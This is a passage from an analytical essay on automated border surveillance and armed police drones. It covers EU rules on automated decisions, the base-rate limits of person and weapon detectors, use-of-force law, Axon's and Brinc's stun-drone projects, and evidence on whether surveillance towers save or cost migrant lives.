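Under European law, it would matter whether a person had really made these decisions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the use of personal data to fight crime, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm a person's legal position or significantly affect that person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule for most other uses of personal data, including ordinary immigration administration. Both rules apply only to data about identifiable people, so they may not cover a blurred thermal image but probably do cover close-up drone video.

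In Ligue des droits humains (2022), the EU's Court of Justice explained what a human check must involve. The case concerned software that searches airline passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Officials had reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 and found that at least five out of six people it picked out had been wrongly matched. The Court required an official to review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, before anyone acted on it. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because people could not find out why the system had picked them and so could not challenge the result.

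Since SCHUFA (2023), a software recommendation may legally count as a decision, even if a person acts on it. A German credit agency had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the decision under the GDPR. If the same reasoning applied to ICE's software, a recommendation to detain would count as a decision, because officers almost never departed from the software's recommendations. A tower's alert might count as the decision to send a patrol, but probably not as the decision to arrest anyone.

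Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token review does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. ICE's supervisors had the authority, and in 2013 they overrode a quarter of the recommendations. Hausman's findings show why a high override rate is not enough to establish that supervision works, and why an agency should count overrides of advice to release separately from overrides of advice to detain. If reviewers reject only advice to release, a wrongly detained person has no real human check.

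Article 11 also has an exception: a state can pass a law that allows fully automated decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to ask for a human to intervene. That right may be enough for a visa refusal, which an official can reverse the following week, but a walker whom a drone has ordered to sit needs a human to intervene while he is still on the ground.

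## Can a machine identify people and judge force?

Before anyone stops a person on foot or uses force on them, a human or a program has to work out who is there and what the law allows. Software is now good at telling people from animals and vehicles, which is part of working out who is there. Judging what the law allows is harder, because it depends on what the person is about to do and whether alternatives might work.

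### Alerts in 2005 and labels in 2026

The DHS Office of Inspector General assessed an older generation of border sensors in *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), using alerts that six Border Patrol sectors recorded over five days that spring. The sensors were buried in the ground, reacted to vibration or metal, and could not distinguish people from animals.

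In the three sectors on the Mexican border, sensors sent 29,710 alerts, about one every 44 seconds in each sector, and led to 252 apprehensions. Agents did not establish the cause of 62% of the alerts, because the message went out late, no agent was free, or the agent took too long to arrive. Of the alerts whose cause they did establish, 92% came from things like traffic, trains, animals, weather and faulty equipment. The other 8% came from people crossing illegally, and agents caught only about a quarter of those. On the Canadian border, 2,077 alerts led to five apprehensions.

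These figures are a poor guide to detector error. A sensor that reports a rancher's truck has worked correctly, but the inspectors counted the truck as a false alarm because agents had no reason to stop it. Cameras scored far better on the same count, with apprehensions after 57% of their 155 reports. But operators filed a report only after seeing something suspicious, so they had already screened out harmless detections such as cows.

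An autonomous tower takes over that weeding. GDIT gives no error rates for its software in Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*, and CBP does not appear to have published any for its towers. EFF quotes a review by the department's inspector general that found CBP lacked "a standard process and accurate data" for assessing its technology. EFF also reports that Border Patrol stations in the Rio Grande Valley credited one type of tower with helping in 500 cases in six months, although Texas had no towers of that type. In June 2026, MacLeod told Congress that CBP still needed to measure its performance on the northern border better.

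Researchers have published error rates for other person detectors, mostly ones meant for cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Xinyue Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on thousands of street photographs and found that the proportion of children they missed was 20% higher than that of adults. A car's camera works at much shorter range than a border tower's, so the figure should not be applied to the desert. But a child also fills less of a tower's picture than an adult, and a single average for "people" would hide any difference in error rates. CBP would have to publish separate rates for children, for groups walking close together, and for hot evenings, when the ground is nearly as warm as a body and a thermal camera picks up little contrast.

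### How much a distant camera can show

A surveillance tower can correctly detect a person but misidentify what he is carrying. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail observers needed in an image. Converted into pixels, his results mean that observers needed about 2 pixels across an object to notice it, 8 to recognise what kind of thing it was, and 13 to identify it more exactly.

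If a man is half a metre wide and a camera puts eight pixels across him, each pixel covers about six centimetres. A rifle barrel is about two centimetres wide and a walking stick about three, so both are narrower than one pixel. To put even two pixels across the stick, the camera would need to be four times closer or zoom in four times further. Johnson tested human observers, and software can do better by combining several frames or learning how people hold a rifle. Still, an advertised range for detecting people does not show how far away a label such as "person with rifle" can be trusted.

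Defense One reported that GDIT's newest towers analyse images themselves, so they do not have to send full-quality video to people. This lets a tower use a satellite link where faster connections are impractical. But an agent who has to confirm that someone is carrying a rifle may see a poorer picture than the one the software analysed.

### What an alert is worth

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false alerts when few of the objects passing it are people. Suppose 1,000 moving objects pass a tower and 20 of them are people. If the detector finds 95% of the people and mislabels 2% of the other objects as people, it will produce 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones.

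- People it reports: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Other objects it reports as people: 980 × 0.02 = 19.6
- Share of alerts that are people: 19 / 38.6 = 49%

If 12 of the 20 people crossed unlawfully and the detector finds them as reliably as it finds the others, they account for 11.4 of the 38.6 alerts, or about 30%. Cattle, blowing bushes, ranchers, hikers and perhaps other agents trigger the rest. Even a correct alert does not show that the person is dangerous, because crossing a border unlawfully is not evidence of violence.

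In general, if p is the proportion of moving objects that are people, d the detection rate and f the rate of false labels, then:

share of alerts that are people = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The same detector performs very differently as p changes:

| People among 1,000 moving objects | Alerts | Share of alerts that are people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 9% |
| 20 | 39 | 49% |
| 200 | 206 | 92% |

A vendor who demonstrates a tower beside a busy trail could therefore correctly report that 92% of its alerts were right, while an agency that moved the same tower to a quiet valley would find that most of its alerts there were wrong. A fall in crossings has the same effect, because cattle still set off false alerts. An agency that wants fewer wasted trips gains most by reducing false labels. In the middle row, halving f raises the share of correct alerts from 49% to 66%, while raising d from 95% to 99%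 barely changes it. A higher detection rate matters mainly because the tower misses fewer people.

False alarms are a bigger problem with weapons. Suppose one person in a hundred carries a rifle, and the software recognises 90% of rifles but also reports one on 2% of unarmed people. Among 1,000 people, it correctly labels 9 of the 10 who are armed and wrongly labels about 20 of the 990 who are not. More than two-thirds of its "person with rifle" labels are wrong, and some of the people it labels correctly are hunters or ranchers. An agent who sees such a label has good reason to look again, but the label is very weak grounds for using force.

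### What police must establish before using force

Asaro relied on the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Principle 4 requires officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Principle 9 allows them to use firearms against a person only in self-defence or to defend others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists or tries to escape. Even then, they may use firearms only if milder means are not enough, and may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless that would endanger someone or be clearly pointless.

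A stun weapon is not a firearm in the usual sense, so officers need a rule for lesser threats too. The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons treats stun darts as a way to incapacitate someone at a distance who poses an imminent threat of injury, and it warns about the falls that follow. CBP's 2021 use-of-force policy also requires a danger to a person. Agents may use a stun weapon on someone whose active resistance they reasonably believe may injure them or another person.

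American law as a whole is looser than the UN standard. Asaro objects that some US rules allow officers to use force merely to make someone obey a lawful order, or to use lethal force on fleeing people who pose no significant risk. An engineer could follow such rules perfectly and still build a robot that violates human rights, so Asaro thinks engineers should use the international standard wherever it is stricter. Using a robot doesn't make the constitutional test stricter. According to the ACLU, it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a firearm or a remotely controlled robot.

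Proportionality works differently for soldiers. A commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the deaths of enemy soldiers don't count against the attack. In policing, an officer must first weigh the harm to the person they are aiming at. An officer may not shoot a sleeping smuggler, even one wanted for murder, although a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy.

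Brehm finds some room for lawful autonomous weapons where the law of war allows force against a whole category of people, but extremely little in policing, where every use of force needs an individual reason. Even software that recognised unlawful crossers perfectly would therefore give a border agent no reason to use a weapon, whereas perfect recognition of enemy uniforms would settle much of what a soldier needs to know.

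### Six judgements

The policing rules break down into at least six judgements, and a machine can already help with each of them to some degree.

| Judgement | What software can do now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an imminent threat? | Flag a weapon-shaped object or someone running at an agent | Whether an attack is about to happen |
| What does the person intend? | Guess from video and speech | How often the guess is right in a real confrontation |
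| Would milder means work? | Compare the options in its program, such as waiting or following | Options that nobody programmed |
| Has the person had a warning? | Give one in many languages | Whether the person heard it, understood it and could obey |
| Is the person surrendering? | Recognise raised hands in a clear view | Less obvious signs |
| Does anyone need medical care? | Notice that someone isn't moving, call for help, drop supplies | What is wrong, and how to treat it |

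A machine can already give a warning and call for help, and the remaining problems with those tasks are mostly engineering ones. Machines recognize surrender less reliably. The title of Asaro (2016), *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, echoes a protest slogan about people who raised their hands to police. Software can learn to recognize that gesture, but a person may also raise an arm to shield their eyes from a searchlight, someone holding a child cannot raise both hands, and some people freeze. A program that counts only raised hands as surrender may use force on people who have given up in some other way.

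Threat and intent are harder to judge because the movements Asaro described are ambiguous, though a program may well guess their meaning correctly most of the time. Before letting the program use force, an agency would need to know how often it misjudges frightened people at night, which is difficult to test realistically. The agency would also need to be able to explain afterwards why it used force. Brehm thinks people must stay involved enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular case. To explain a score of 0.93 for "hostile", someone would have to say which movements produced it and why they were threatening.

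Whether milder means would work also depends on what equipment the police have. Schneier's *Robot Police Officers* describes a video that the Sacramento County sheriff's office published in June 2026, in which a drone pilot uses a powerful magnet to take a knife from a man hiding in a garage. A police force that owns such a drone will find it harder to argue that it had to shock a man armed with a knife. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, similarly argued that in most situations a robot that can deliver a lethal attack could deliver tear gas instead. Better robots can therefore make force less necessary, provided that someone thinks of the alternative. EFF doubts that a remote operator will do so, because an officer on the scene generally has better information about chances to calm things down.

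At present, software can carry out some of the duties that accompany the use of force, such as warning people and summoning aid, and can supply evidence about weapons and movements. Without good test results on how well it judges threat, intent and milder means, an agency has no basis for letting it decide whether to use force.

### The stun drone at the border

The idea of arming border drones is older than the present towers. Asaro notes that documents EFF obtained in 2013 showed that CBP had considered mounting non-lethal weapons on its Predator drones to immobilise suspicious people. In 2015 North Dakota passed a law allowing police drones to carry stun weapons and tear gas.

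The Intercept (2021) obtained a 2018 sales video made by Brinc, an American drone company. In it, the founder, Blake Resnick, then about 18, stands in the desert beside a metal box with solar panels. Boxes like it would line the border, each holding a drone with a thermal camera, software to detect people, and a stun gun. When a drone found someone "suspicious", a Border Patrol agent would question the person through its speaker. In the demonstration, an actor called José refuses to show identification, points a gun at the drone and walks away. The drone fires darts into his back and he collapses.

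Shooting José is much easier to justify than shooting most people the drone would meet, but it still fails the UN test because he threatens a machine, and by the time the drone fires he is walking away with nobody near him. The shot would fail the test even if an agent gave the order.

Resnick told The Intercept that he had wanted to reduce the risk of gunfights between officers and armed traffickers. Agents would have to face José later, and he has shown that he will point a gun. But a standard Taser discharge lasts five seconds, after which most people can get up, and José would still have his gun. If the nearest agents are thirty minutes away, the drone must either shock him repeatedly, at growing risk to his life, or let him walk on. If he hit his head when he fell, he would also wait half an hour for the medical help that Principle 5 requires at the earliest possible moment. The drone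 could instead follow him and alert the agents that he is armed, which would be milder and would probably work better.

Brinc's patent covered more than the video showed. It named the Taser X26, a discontinued model that a Reuters investigation linked to a higher cardiac risk than other models. It also listed pepper spray, rubber bullets, and microwave and plasma weapons. The drone would try to identify people by comparing their faces with a State Department database. This would be little help with someone who had never applied for an American visa or passport. Jacinta Gonzalez of Mijente, a migrant rights group, told The Intercept that a real drone would most likely find families and people in a health crisis.

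Resnick says the company faked the shock with compressed gas, never built a drone with a working stun gun, and dropped the project in 2018. He now calls the technology unethical and "prone to disastrous misuse". Brinc has committed to not selling armed drones. According to Motorola Solutions, Brinc's Guardian drone can carry defibrillators, flotation devices and Narcan, a treatment for opioid overdoses.

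### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes the Taser, had a more carefully limited idea. It asked its AI ethics board to assess Project Ion, in which police would use a drone with a Taser where they might otherwise have to shoot someone. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that the board deliberated for more than a year, but its 12 members quickly agreed to rule out some uses, including crowd control at protests and patrolling the border.

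The board members disagreed about the rest. Police members described cases in which officers had shot people whom a stun drone might have saved, and all the members saw the appeal. But the board feared that officers would use force more often overall and that distance would dehumanise the people they targeted. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the vote, said that however good the design, some members could not trust some 18,000 American police agencies, given the "overall variance" among them. The board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot.

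It makes sense that members who disagreed about standoffs agreed about the border. In a standoff, police already know who the dangerous person is, and they may be able to use the drone instead of shooting. A border patrol searches among people who mostly threaten nobody, so nearly every mistake subjects someone to force who would otherwise have faced none.

A few weeks after the vote, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced stun drones for schools. Fortune (2022) reported his suggestion that a drone might carry up to four darts and a loudspeaker, and could ram an attacker if the darts failed. Nine of the 12 ethics board members resigned. *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reports that Axon stopped work within days. Government Fleet quoted Smith as calling the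 school drone "an idea, not a product".

Early in 2023 he was still discussing the idea with teachers and school boards. Axon has since moved much further into robotics. It bought a maker of military drones (The Markup, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) and began to offer tactical robots to American police (McNabb, *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies*, 2025). In November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a $1.2 billion deal (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*, 2026). One company now has the weapon, the aircraft and the police customers, though none of these deals shows that Axon has resumed work on the stun drone.

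Campaigners think there is little time left to make rules. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that fears about these drones are no longer premature or science fiction. EFF, where he works, wants laws that ban police drones and robots from inflicting any bodily harm, including by stunning, pepper-spraying or ramming people. The Policing Project at New York University, which worked with Axon's board, calls for a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by robots. It argues that police oversight is currently too weak and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. Those reasons might no longer apply if oversight improved and the research were reassuring, whereas EFF wants to ban even uses that seem reasonable.

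### Force to protect a robot

If a man throws rocks at a drone that is following him, human rights law does not let officers hurt him just to save the drone. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from American law, in which a robot is property and has no right of self-preservation.

They also argue that the man may have a right to attack the robot. American self-defence law requires a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. The belief can be reasonable even if it is mistaken. In their example, someone is walking home tired at night while a robot rolls quietly behind at a distance it is programmed to treat as safe. When the robot speeds up to overtake, the walker could reasonably think it is attacking. Because the robot is only property, destroying it may be a proportionate response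 even to a fairly small threat.

Zhu and colleagues wrote about ground robots and left out drones, which usually stay too far away to threaten anyone. A drone with stun darts would have to come within about ten metres, and a person who saw it descend would have good reason to be afraid. A person who attacked it would have a weaker claim of self-defence if it were clearly marked as a police drone and announced itself, since American law gives people little right to resist officers who are acting lawfully. But if software treated every attack on the drone as proof of hostility, it could shock someone who was acting in self-defence.

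Someone might still defend modest force as protection of property, since courts allow owners to use some force for that purpose, but not to inflict serious injury. In Katko v. Briney (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a thief in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against them because owners may not protect property with a device that inflicts force they could not lawfully use in person.

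Force is even harder to justify as necessary when someone attacks a drone, because the drone can fly higher. A ground robot has fewer ways to escape, but it can back away, sound an alarm and film the attacker. Agents can then arrest him for damaging government property, and the agency can replace the robot.

The answer changes only when losing the robot would endanger a person. If a man tries to bring down a drone carrying a float to a drowning child, an officer may be justified in using force against him to protect the child. If he tries to pull a gun off an armed robot, he endangers the people nearby, but an agency can avoid that danger by not arming the robot.

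## Does automated surveillance save lives or cost them?

A surveillance tower can save a lost walker only if its software detects her, an agent reads the alert, and someone reaches her in time. The same tower can also lead to a death without detecting anyone, if people take a longer route to avoid it and run out of water.

Border authorities told Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* that smugglers are to blame for the deaths and that agents need high-tech surveillance to find and save people. But the idea that enforcement moves people onto harder routes also comes from official planning. When the Border Patrol was closing off the easy crossings around El Paso and San Diego in the 1990s, its planners expected people to move to "more hostile terrain, less suited for crossing and more suited for enforcement", and thought the hardship would deter them. *An Elusive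 Viewshed*, a study of rescue beacons in the Arizona desert, quotes the plan and reports that the routes did move and recorded deaths rose steeply. Most deaths in the 1990s had been from vehicle accidents, but from the early 2000s most were from exposure and dehydration. This happened before today's towers existed, so it shows what enforcement in general can do to routes but is little evidence of the effect of towers in particular.

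The Border Patrol recorded an average of 359 deaths a year in the southwest borderlands between fiscal 1998 and 2021, according to The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants*. Researchers cited by The Intercept (2023) estimate that at least 10,000 people died over two and a half decades, and most of them think the true number is much higher because undiscovered bodies aren't counted.

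### The 2026 investigation

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published *Dying on Camera*, the first comprehensive comparison of where migrants died with where surveillance towers stood. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the method. The reporters spent fifteen months on it and interviewed more than 45 people. For Arizona, California and New Mexico, they relied mainly on records compiled by the aid groups Humane Borders and No More Deaths. Texas has no public database, so they asked the sheriffs of 17 counties for their files. Fourteen sent usable records, totalling more than 4,000 pages, and some charged up to $1,300. After dropping cases with no precise location, the reporters had nearly 4,000 deaths since 2015.

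The researchers started with EFF's map, which listed 585 towers in January 2026. They checked the coordinates against satellite images and used older images to estimate when each tower was built. The director of the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, helped them estimate dates of death from descriptions of the bodies. They could then assess whether a tower was already there when a person died nearby.

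More than 1,050 of the migrant deaths, or about one in four, occurred within a surveillance tower's advertised range. According to Newsroom America's account of the results, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one such death within range. More than 110 of the deaths occurred near autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021. The total is probably too low, because government records suggest that about 800 towers exist and the reporters could locate only about 600.

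José Morales Bernal, one of the dead, crossed into southern New Mexico on the morning of 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. O'Donnell and Guo write that his crossing "should have triggered a chain of technological alerts and human responses", because he was walking within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Workers at a landfill site were the first to notice him. His body lay 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower, and the autopsy concluded that he had died of exposure.

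At 110 metres, distance cannot explain a failure to detect him. The tower might have been out of order, the software might have labelled him as something else, or the tower might have sent an alert that nobody followed up. Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials told the reporters that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle and that towers had failed to capture some crossings. Agents also said they were stretched too thin to answer every alert. The interviews cannot establish which failure is more common, which matters a great deal because unanswered alerts call for more agents and wrong labels call for better software.

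Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed anyone. Both points are fair, but if the towers did detect these people, detection did not save them and the weakness lies in the response. CBP's spokesman, Hilton Beckham, said the agency judges the technology on detection, coordination of the response, agents' safety and "mission outcomes". A tower could do well on the first three measures even if people died within its view.

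Within days of the investigation's publication, Delia Ramirez, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, announced a bill to end the tower programme on the southern border. She said the towers "just don't work", according to *Lawmaker Moves to End Border Surveillance Tower Program After Investigation* (2026). Judging whether they work would also require knowing how many people agents reached alive because of a tower, which the investigation could not count.

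### What a death within range means

Hills, gullies and trees can block a camera's view of places within its advertised range, so the reporters modelled the terrain to see whether it would have done so. Across the whole border, they found that most of the deaths were outside the towers' blind spots. According to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), Times of San Diego counted at least 138 sets of remains within range of a tower around Otay Mountain, near San Diego, over four years, and found that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places where they lay.

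One of the 138 was Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, and her case is probably typical in how little anyone can establish about it. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) reports that she crossed on 14 September 2025 and sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. That afternoon she told them she could not go on. Searchers collected her remains about two weeks later. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile (1.6 kilometres) away in plain view, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill. According to an internal memo from October 2024, 30% of the older type of tower were broken, and the Border Patrol did not say whether the General Dynamics tower was working.

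An autonomous surveillance tower may miss a dying person even when its camera works and has a clear view. These towers rely on radar to detect movement, but a person with heatstroke will often crawl under a bush for shade and lie still. Hot ground can also hide her from a thermal camera. The best chance of saving her comes hours earlier, while she is still walking and looks like any other walker. To rescue people like her, the agency would have to treat an ordinary alert in extreme heat as a possible emergency and send someone even when it has no agents to spare for an arrest.

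The dates are also uncertain, because a skeleton may have lain in the desert for months or years, and satellite images only show that a tower went up between one picture and the next. Some of the 1,050 may have died shortly before the nearby tower was built. The count also leaves out people whom the towers failed to detect but who died farther away, such as someone who walks past three towers and collapses ten miles further on.

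The most serious limit is that the count has no comparison. CBP puts towers where people cross, which is also where they die, so many deaths would fall within range of towers even if the towers had no effect. If 15 people a year used to die in a valley, and a new tower helped agents reach five of them in time, the investigation would record ten deaths within range. It would also record ten if the tower rescued nobody but scared a third of the walkers into the next valley, where eight of them died outside its range.

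The investigation is therefore good evidence that towers often fail to bring help to people within their range. More than a thousand cases are too many to attribute to freak accidents, and the terrain analysis addresses the most obvious objection. The investigation cannot show whether the towers raised or lowered the number of deaths. It also cannot show whether the software or the response failed in any one case, because CBP does not disclose which alerts came in around a death and usually deletes the video after 30 days.

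### Longer routes in Arizona

Samuel Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, has studied whether surveillance moves people onto deadlier ground. *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) covers one busy corridor between Sonora and Arizona. Nobody has a record of where migrants walked, so the researchers modelled their routes with a method from archaeology and military science that estimates how much energy a person spends crossing a piece of land. They compared the results with changes in border equipment and the places where searchers had found remains.

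A formula that Kent Pandolf and two colleagues developed for the US Army in 1977 shows how such an estimate works. It gives the power in watts that a walker's body uses:

M = 1.5W + 2(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

W is the person's weight and L the load, both in kilograms. V is the speed in metres per second, G is the slope in per cent, and η is a factor for the ground, about 1.1 for a dirt road and 1.5 for heavy brush. For a person who weighs 70 kilograms and carries ten litres of water on a flat dirt road at four kilometres an hour, the formula gives about 270 watts, or 244 kilojoules per kilometre. For the same person climbing a 10% slope through heavy brush at two and a half kilometres an hour, it gives about 490 watts, or 700 kilojoules per kilometre. Each kilometre of the harder ground takes nearly three times as much energy and 60% more time, but the person can't carry any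 more water.

Chambers and colleagues found a significant correlation between the location of surveillance technology, migrants' routes and the places where people died. They call this a third "funnel effect", in which people who had already left the cities for the desert moved again to even harder parts of it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Chambers's maps show people began crossing hotter and more rugged desert after the government added agents, radar towers and buried motion sensors.

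The main problem with the finding is that the agents, sensors and towers arrived together, so any of them could have moved the routes. Smuggling groups also change routes for their own reasons. The Conversation writes that research on human remains "does demonstrate" that towers pushed migrants onto deadlier paths, but a correlation in one corridor doesn't support so strong a claim. Coda Story is more accurate in saying that there is little research on the question. Still, it is plausible that towers have this effect. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* reports that RAND's 2020 study of the towers concluded that their likely effect in deterring crossings outweighs what they add to agents' knowledge of the area. If towers deter some people from crossing, they probably also lead some of the others to walk further.

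How many detours would it take to cancel out the rescues? Suppose a tower saves a share q of the people who would otherwise have died within its range, and a share s of all walkers switch to a route that is k times as deadly. If nobody stays at home because of the tower, deaths stay the same when

s = q / (k − 1 + q)

q is the product of the success rates at several steps. If the tower detects 90% of people in danger, agents respond to half of those alerts, and they arrive in time in 60% of those responses, then q is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. These figures are invented, but they show why a detector with a high detection rate may save few people. The table gives the share of walkers who would have to switch before the tower caused more deaths than it prevented.

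| Danger of the new route | Tower saves 27% of those who would have died | Tower saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as deadly | 21% | 33% |
| Three times as deadly | 12% | 20% |
| Five times as deadly | 6% | 11% |

If the tower cuts the risk of death on its route by 27%, about 12% of walkers switching to a route three times as deadly would cancel the benefit. If the tower also persuades a tenth of the walkers not to cross at all, about 15% of the original group would have to switch. Those who stay home may face dangers there, which a count of deaths at the border leaves out.

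### Who finds people alive

Supporters of surveillance can point to the rescue counts that CBP publishes. The Border Patrol reported about 5,000 rescues in fiscal 2020, about 12,800 in 2021 and about 22,000 in 2022. It counts a rescue when a person might have died or been seriously injured if agents had not stepped in, so the count depends heavily on the judgement of the agent who fills in the form. If agents chase a man into a river and then pull him out, that could count as a rescue, even though the chase put him in danger.

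The growth in rescues is also hard to read as success, because it may only mean that more people were in trouble. Crossings rose quickly in those years, and so did deaths, which reached nearly 900 in fiscal 2022 by the Border Patrol's count. Most importantly, the totals do not separate the people a tower found from those whom agents met on patrol or who called for help themselves. Better evidence for the towers would be the number of people in danger whom agents would not have found without them.

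Many rescues begin with a phone call. In one rural county in South Texas with more than a thousand recorded migrant deaths over about twenty years, people in extreme distress call 911, the emergency number, and depend on Border Patrol agents and a mostly volunteer fire department to find them. *Nobody Wants to Die That Way*, a study of these emergency crews, describes them searching scrubland with few staff and little money. Rescuers learn from a call that someone needs help now, which a thermal image does not show. In the Arizona desert, people without a phone signal can make the same request by pressing a button on a beacon, which summons agents. In both cases, people must decide to ask for help, and they may wait too long because rescue by the Border Patrol also means arrest.

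The response to such calls is uneven. No More Deaths examined several hundred emergency cases that a volunteer crisis line handled in Arizona in 2015 and 2016. In 63% of the cases referred to the Border Patrol, the group could not confirm that the agency had made any search. The group campaigns against the Border Patrol, and some searches may have gone unrecorded, but even a much lower figure would be worrying. Bryce Peterson, one of its volunteers, told the 2026 investigation that people in need of rescue "are not a priority". If agents sometimes fail to search for a caller who says she is dying, an alert that reads only "person" will rarely get a better response. Money for rescue crews, phone coverage and beacons might therefore save more people than the same money spent on towers, and it would not give people a reason to take longer routes.

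### Drones and interceptions off Libya

At sea, detection matters even more, since a boat that sinks unseen may leave no survivors and no bodies. Frontex has used an Israeli-made Heron drone from Malta since May 2021, along with chartered planes, to watch the central Mediterranean. Achiume relied on a few reports when she objected that such flights guide the Libyan coastguard to people trying to escape from Libya. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, a research group that reconstructs deaths and abuses at borders, tested that claim with data in *Airborne Complicity* (2022).

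Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics reconstructed the movements of Frontex's aircraft from flight-tracking records and compared them, day by day, with records of where and when Libyan forces had stopped boats. On days when the aircraft spent more hours over the area, Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats. The correlation was moderate and statistically significant. Libyan forces took about 32,400 people back to Libya in 2021, and the two organisations estimated that Frontex's aerial surveillance had contributed to almost a third of those interceptions.

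Calm weather could produce this correlation even if no pilot ever reported a boat, because on calm days more boats set out and aircraft can fly longer. But the researchers also reconstructed individual interceptions, including several on 30 July 2021, in which the drone's flight path suggested that it had been watching a boat before a Libyan patrol vessel reached it. Frontex does not deny that it passes on the positions of boats.

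Frontex replied that the law of the sea requires this. The agency says that its crews alert the responsible rescue centres in the region when they see a boat in distress, and that it does not cooperate directly with the Libyan coastguard. Libya has its own search and rescue zone, so its centre is among those that receive the alert. The reply is a good answer to the charge that Frontex should have kept quiet about a boat in danger, but a weaker one to the complaint that Frontex could also alert nearby charity ships, which would take the passengers to Europe.

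Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics also found that the death rate was lower when charity rescue ships were more likely to reach people, but that Frontex's flights made no meaningful difference to it. This finding is serious because Frontex defends its flights as a way to save lives, but it does not prove that the flights saved nobody. Deaths at sea are so poorly recorded that a modest benefit could go unnoticed, and aircraft that find more wrecks will raise the recorded death rate.

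In the Mediterranean, a drone that guides a Libyan patrol boat to a leaking dinghy may save forty people from drowning but send them to a detention camp where guards torture them. A count of drownings would include only the rescue. A fair assessment of the flights would also have to track what happens to the passengers ashore, which is far harder than counting boats. The contrast between rescue and later harm is less stark on the US border, since agents who find a walker usually also give him water, but what happens after an arrest still depends on whether anyone hears his asylum claim.

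### A study that could settle it

Because CBP has installed its towers over many years, researchers could compare deaths in places that received a tower early with deaths in similar places still waiting for one. Both would have experienced the same changes in policy, weather and smuggling, so subtracting the trend in places without a tower from the trend in places with one would give an estimate of the tower's effect. This would be a much better test than simply comparing deaths before and after. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) made a before-and-after comparison for the fences that followed the Secure Fence Act of 2006 and found a substantial increase in deaths in southern Arizona, but much else changed in those years, including the number of agents.

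The researchers would also have to look beyond the tower's range, or they would count a person who died on a detour as a success. In an invented example, each figure is the number of deaths over five years:

| Area | Before | After | Same area at waiting sites, before and after | Effect of towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within range | 40 | 30 | 40, then 36 | 6 fewer |
| Next 15 kilometres | 20 | 32 | 20, then 18 | 14 more |
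| Both | 60 | 62 | 60, then 54 | 8 more |

An agency that measured only the first row would report that its towers saved lives. Economists who study street cameras face the same problem, because thieves can move to the next street. *Crime and Video Surveillance* measures the effect at different distances from each camera. The way the cameras were placed also helped the study, because officials chose areas with a lot of crime, but a technical procedure unrelated to crime determined the exact block within each area.

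CBP chooses tower sites because people cross there, and it may choose a site just as crossings begin to rise. Deaths near new towers would then increase even if the towers had no effect. Construction delays would help researchers isolate the towers' effect, since a landowner's refusal or a late delivery can hold up one tower but not another on an equally busy trail. Better still, CBP could list comparable sites and build on them in random order. This would not leave any site without a tower for long, because CBP cannot build them all at once anyway.

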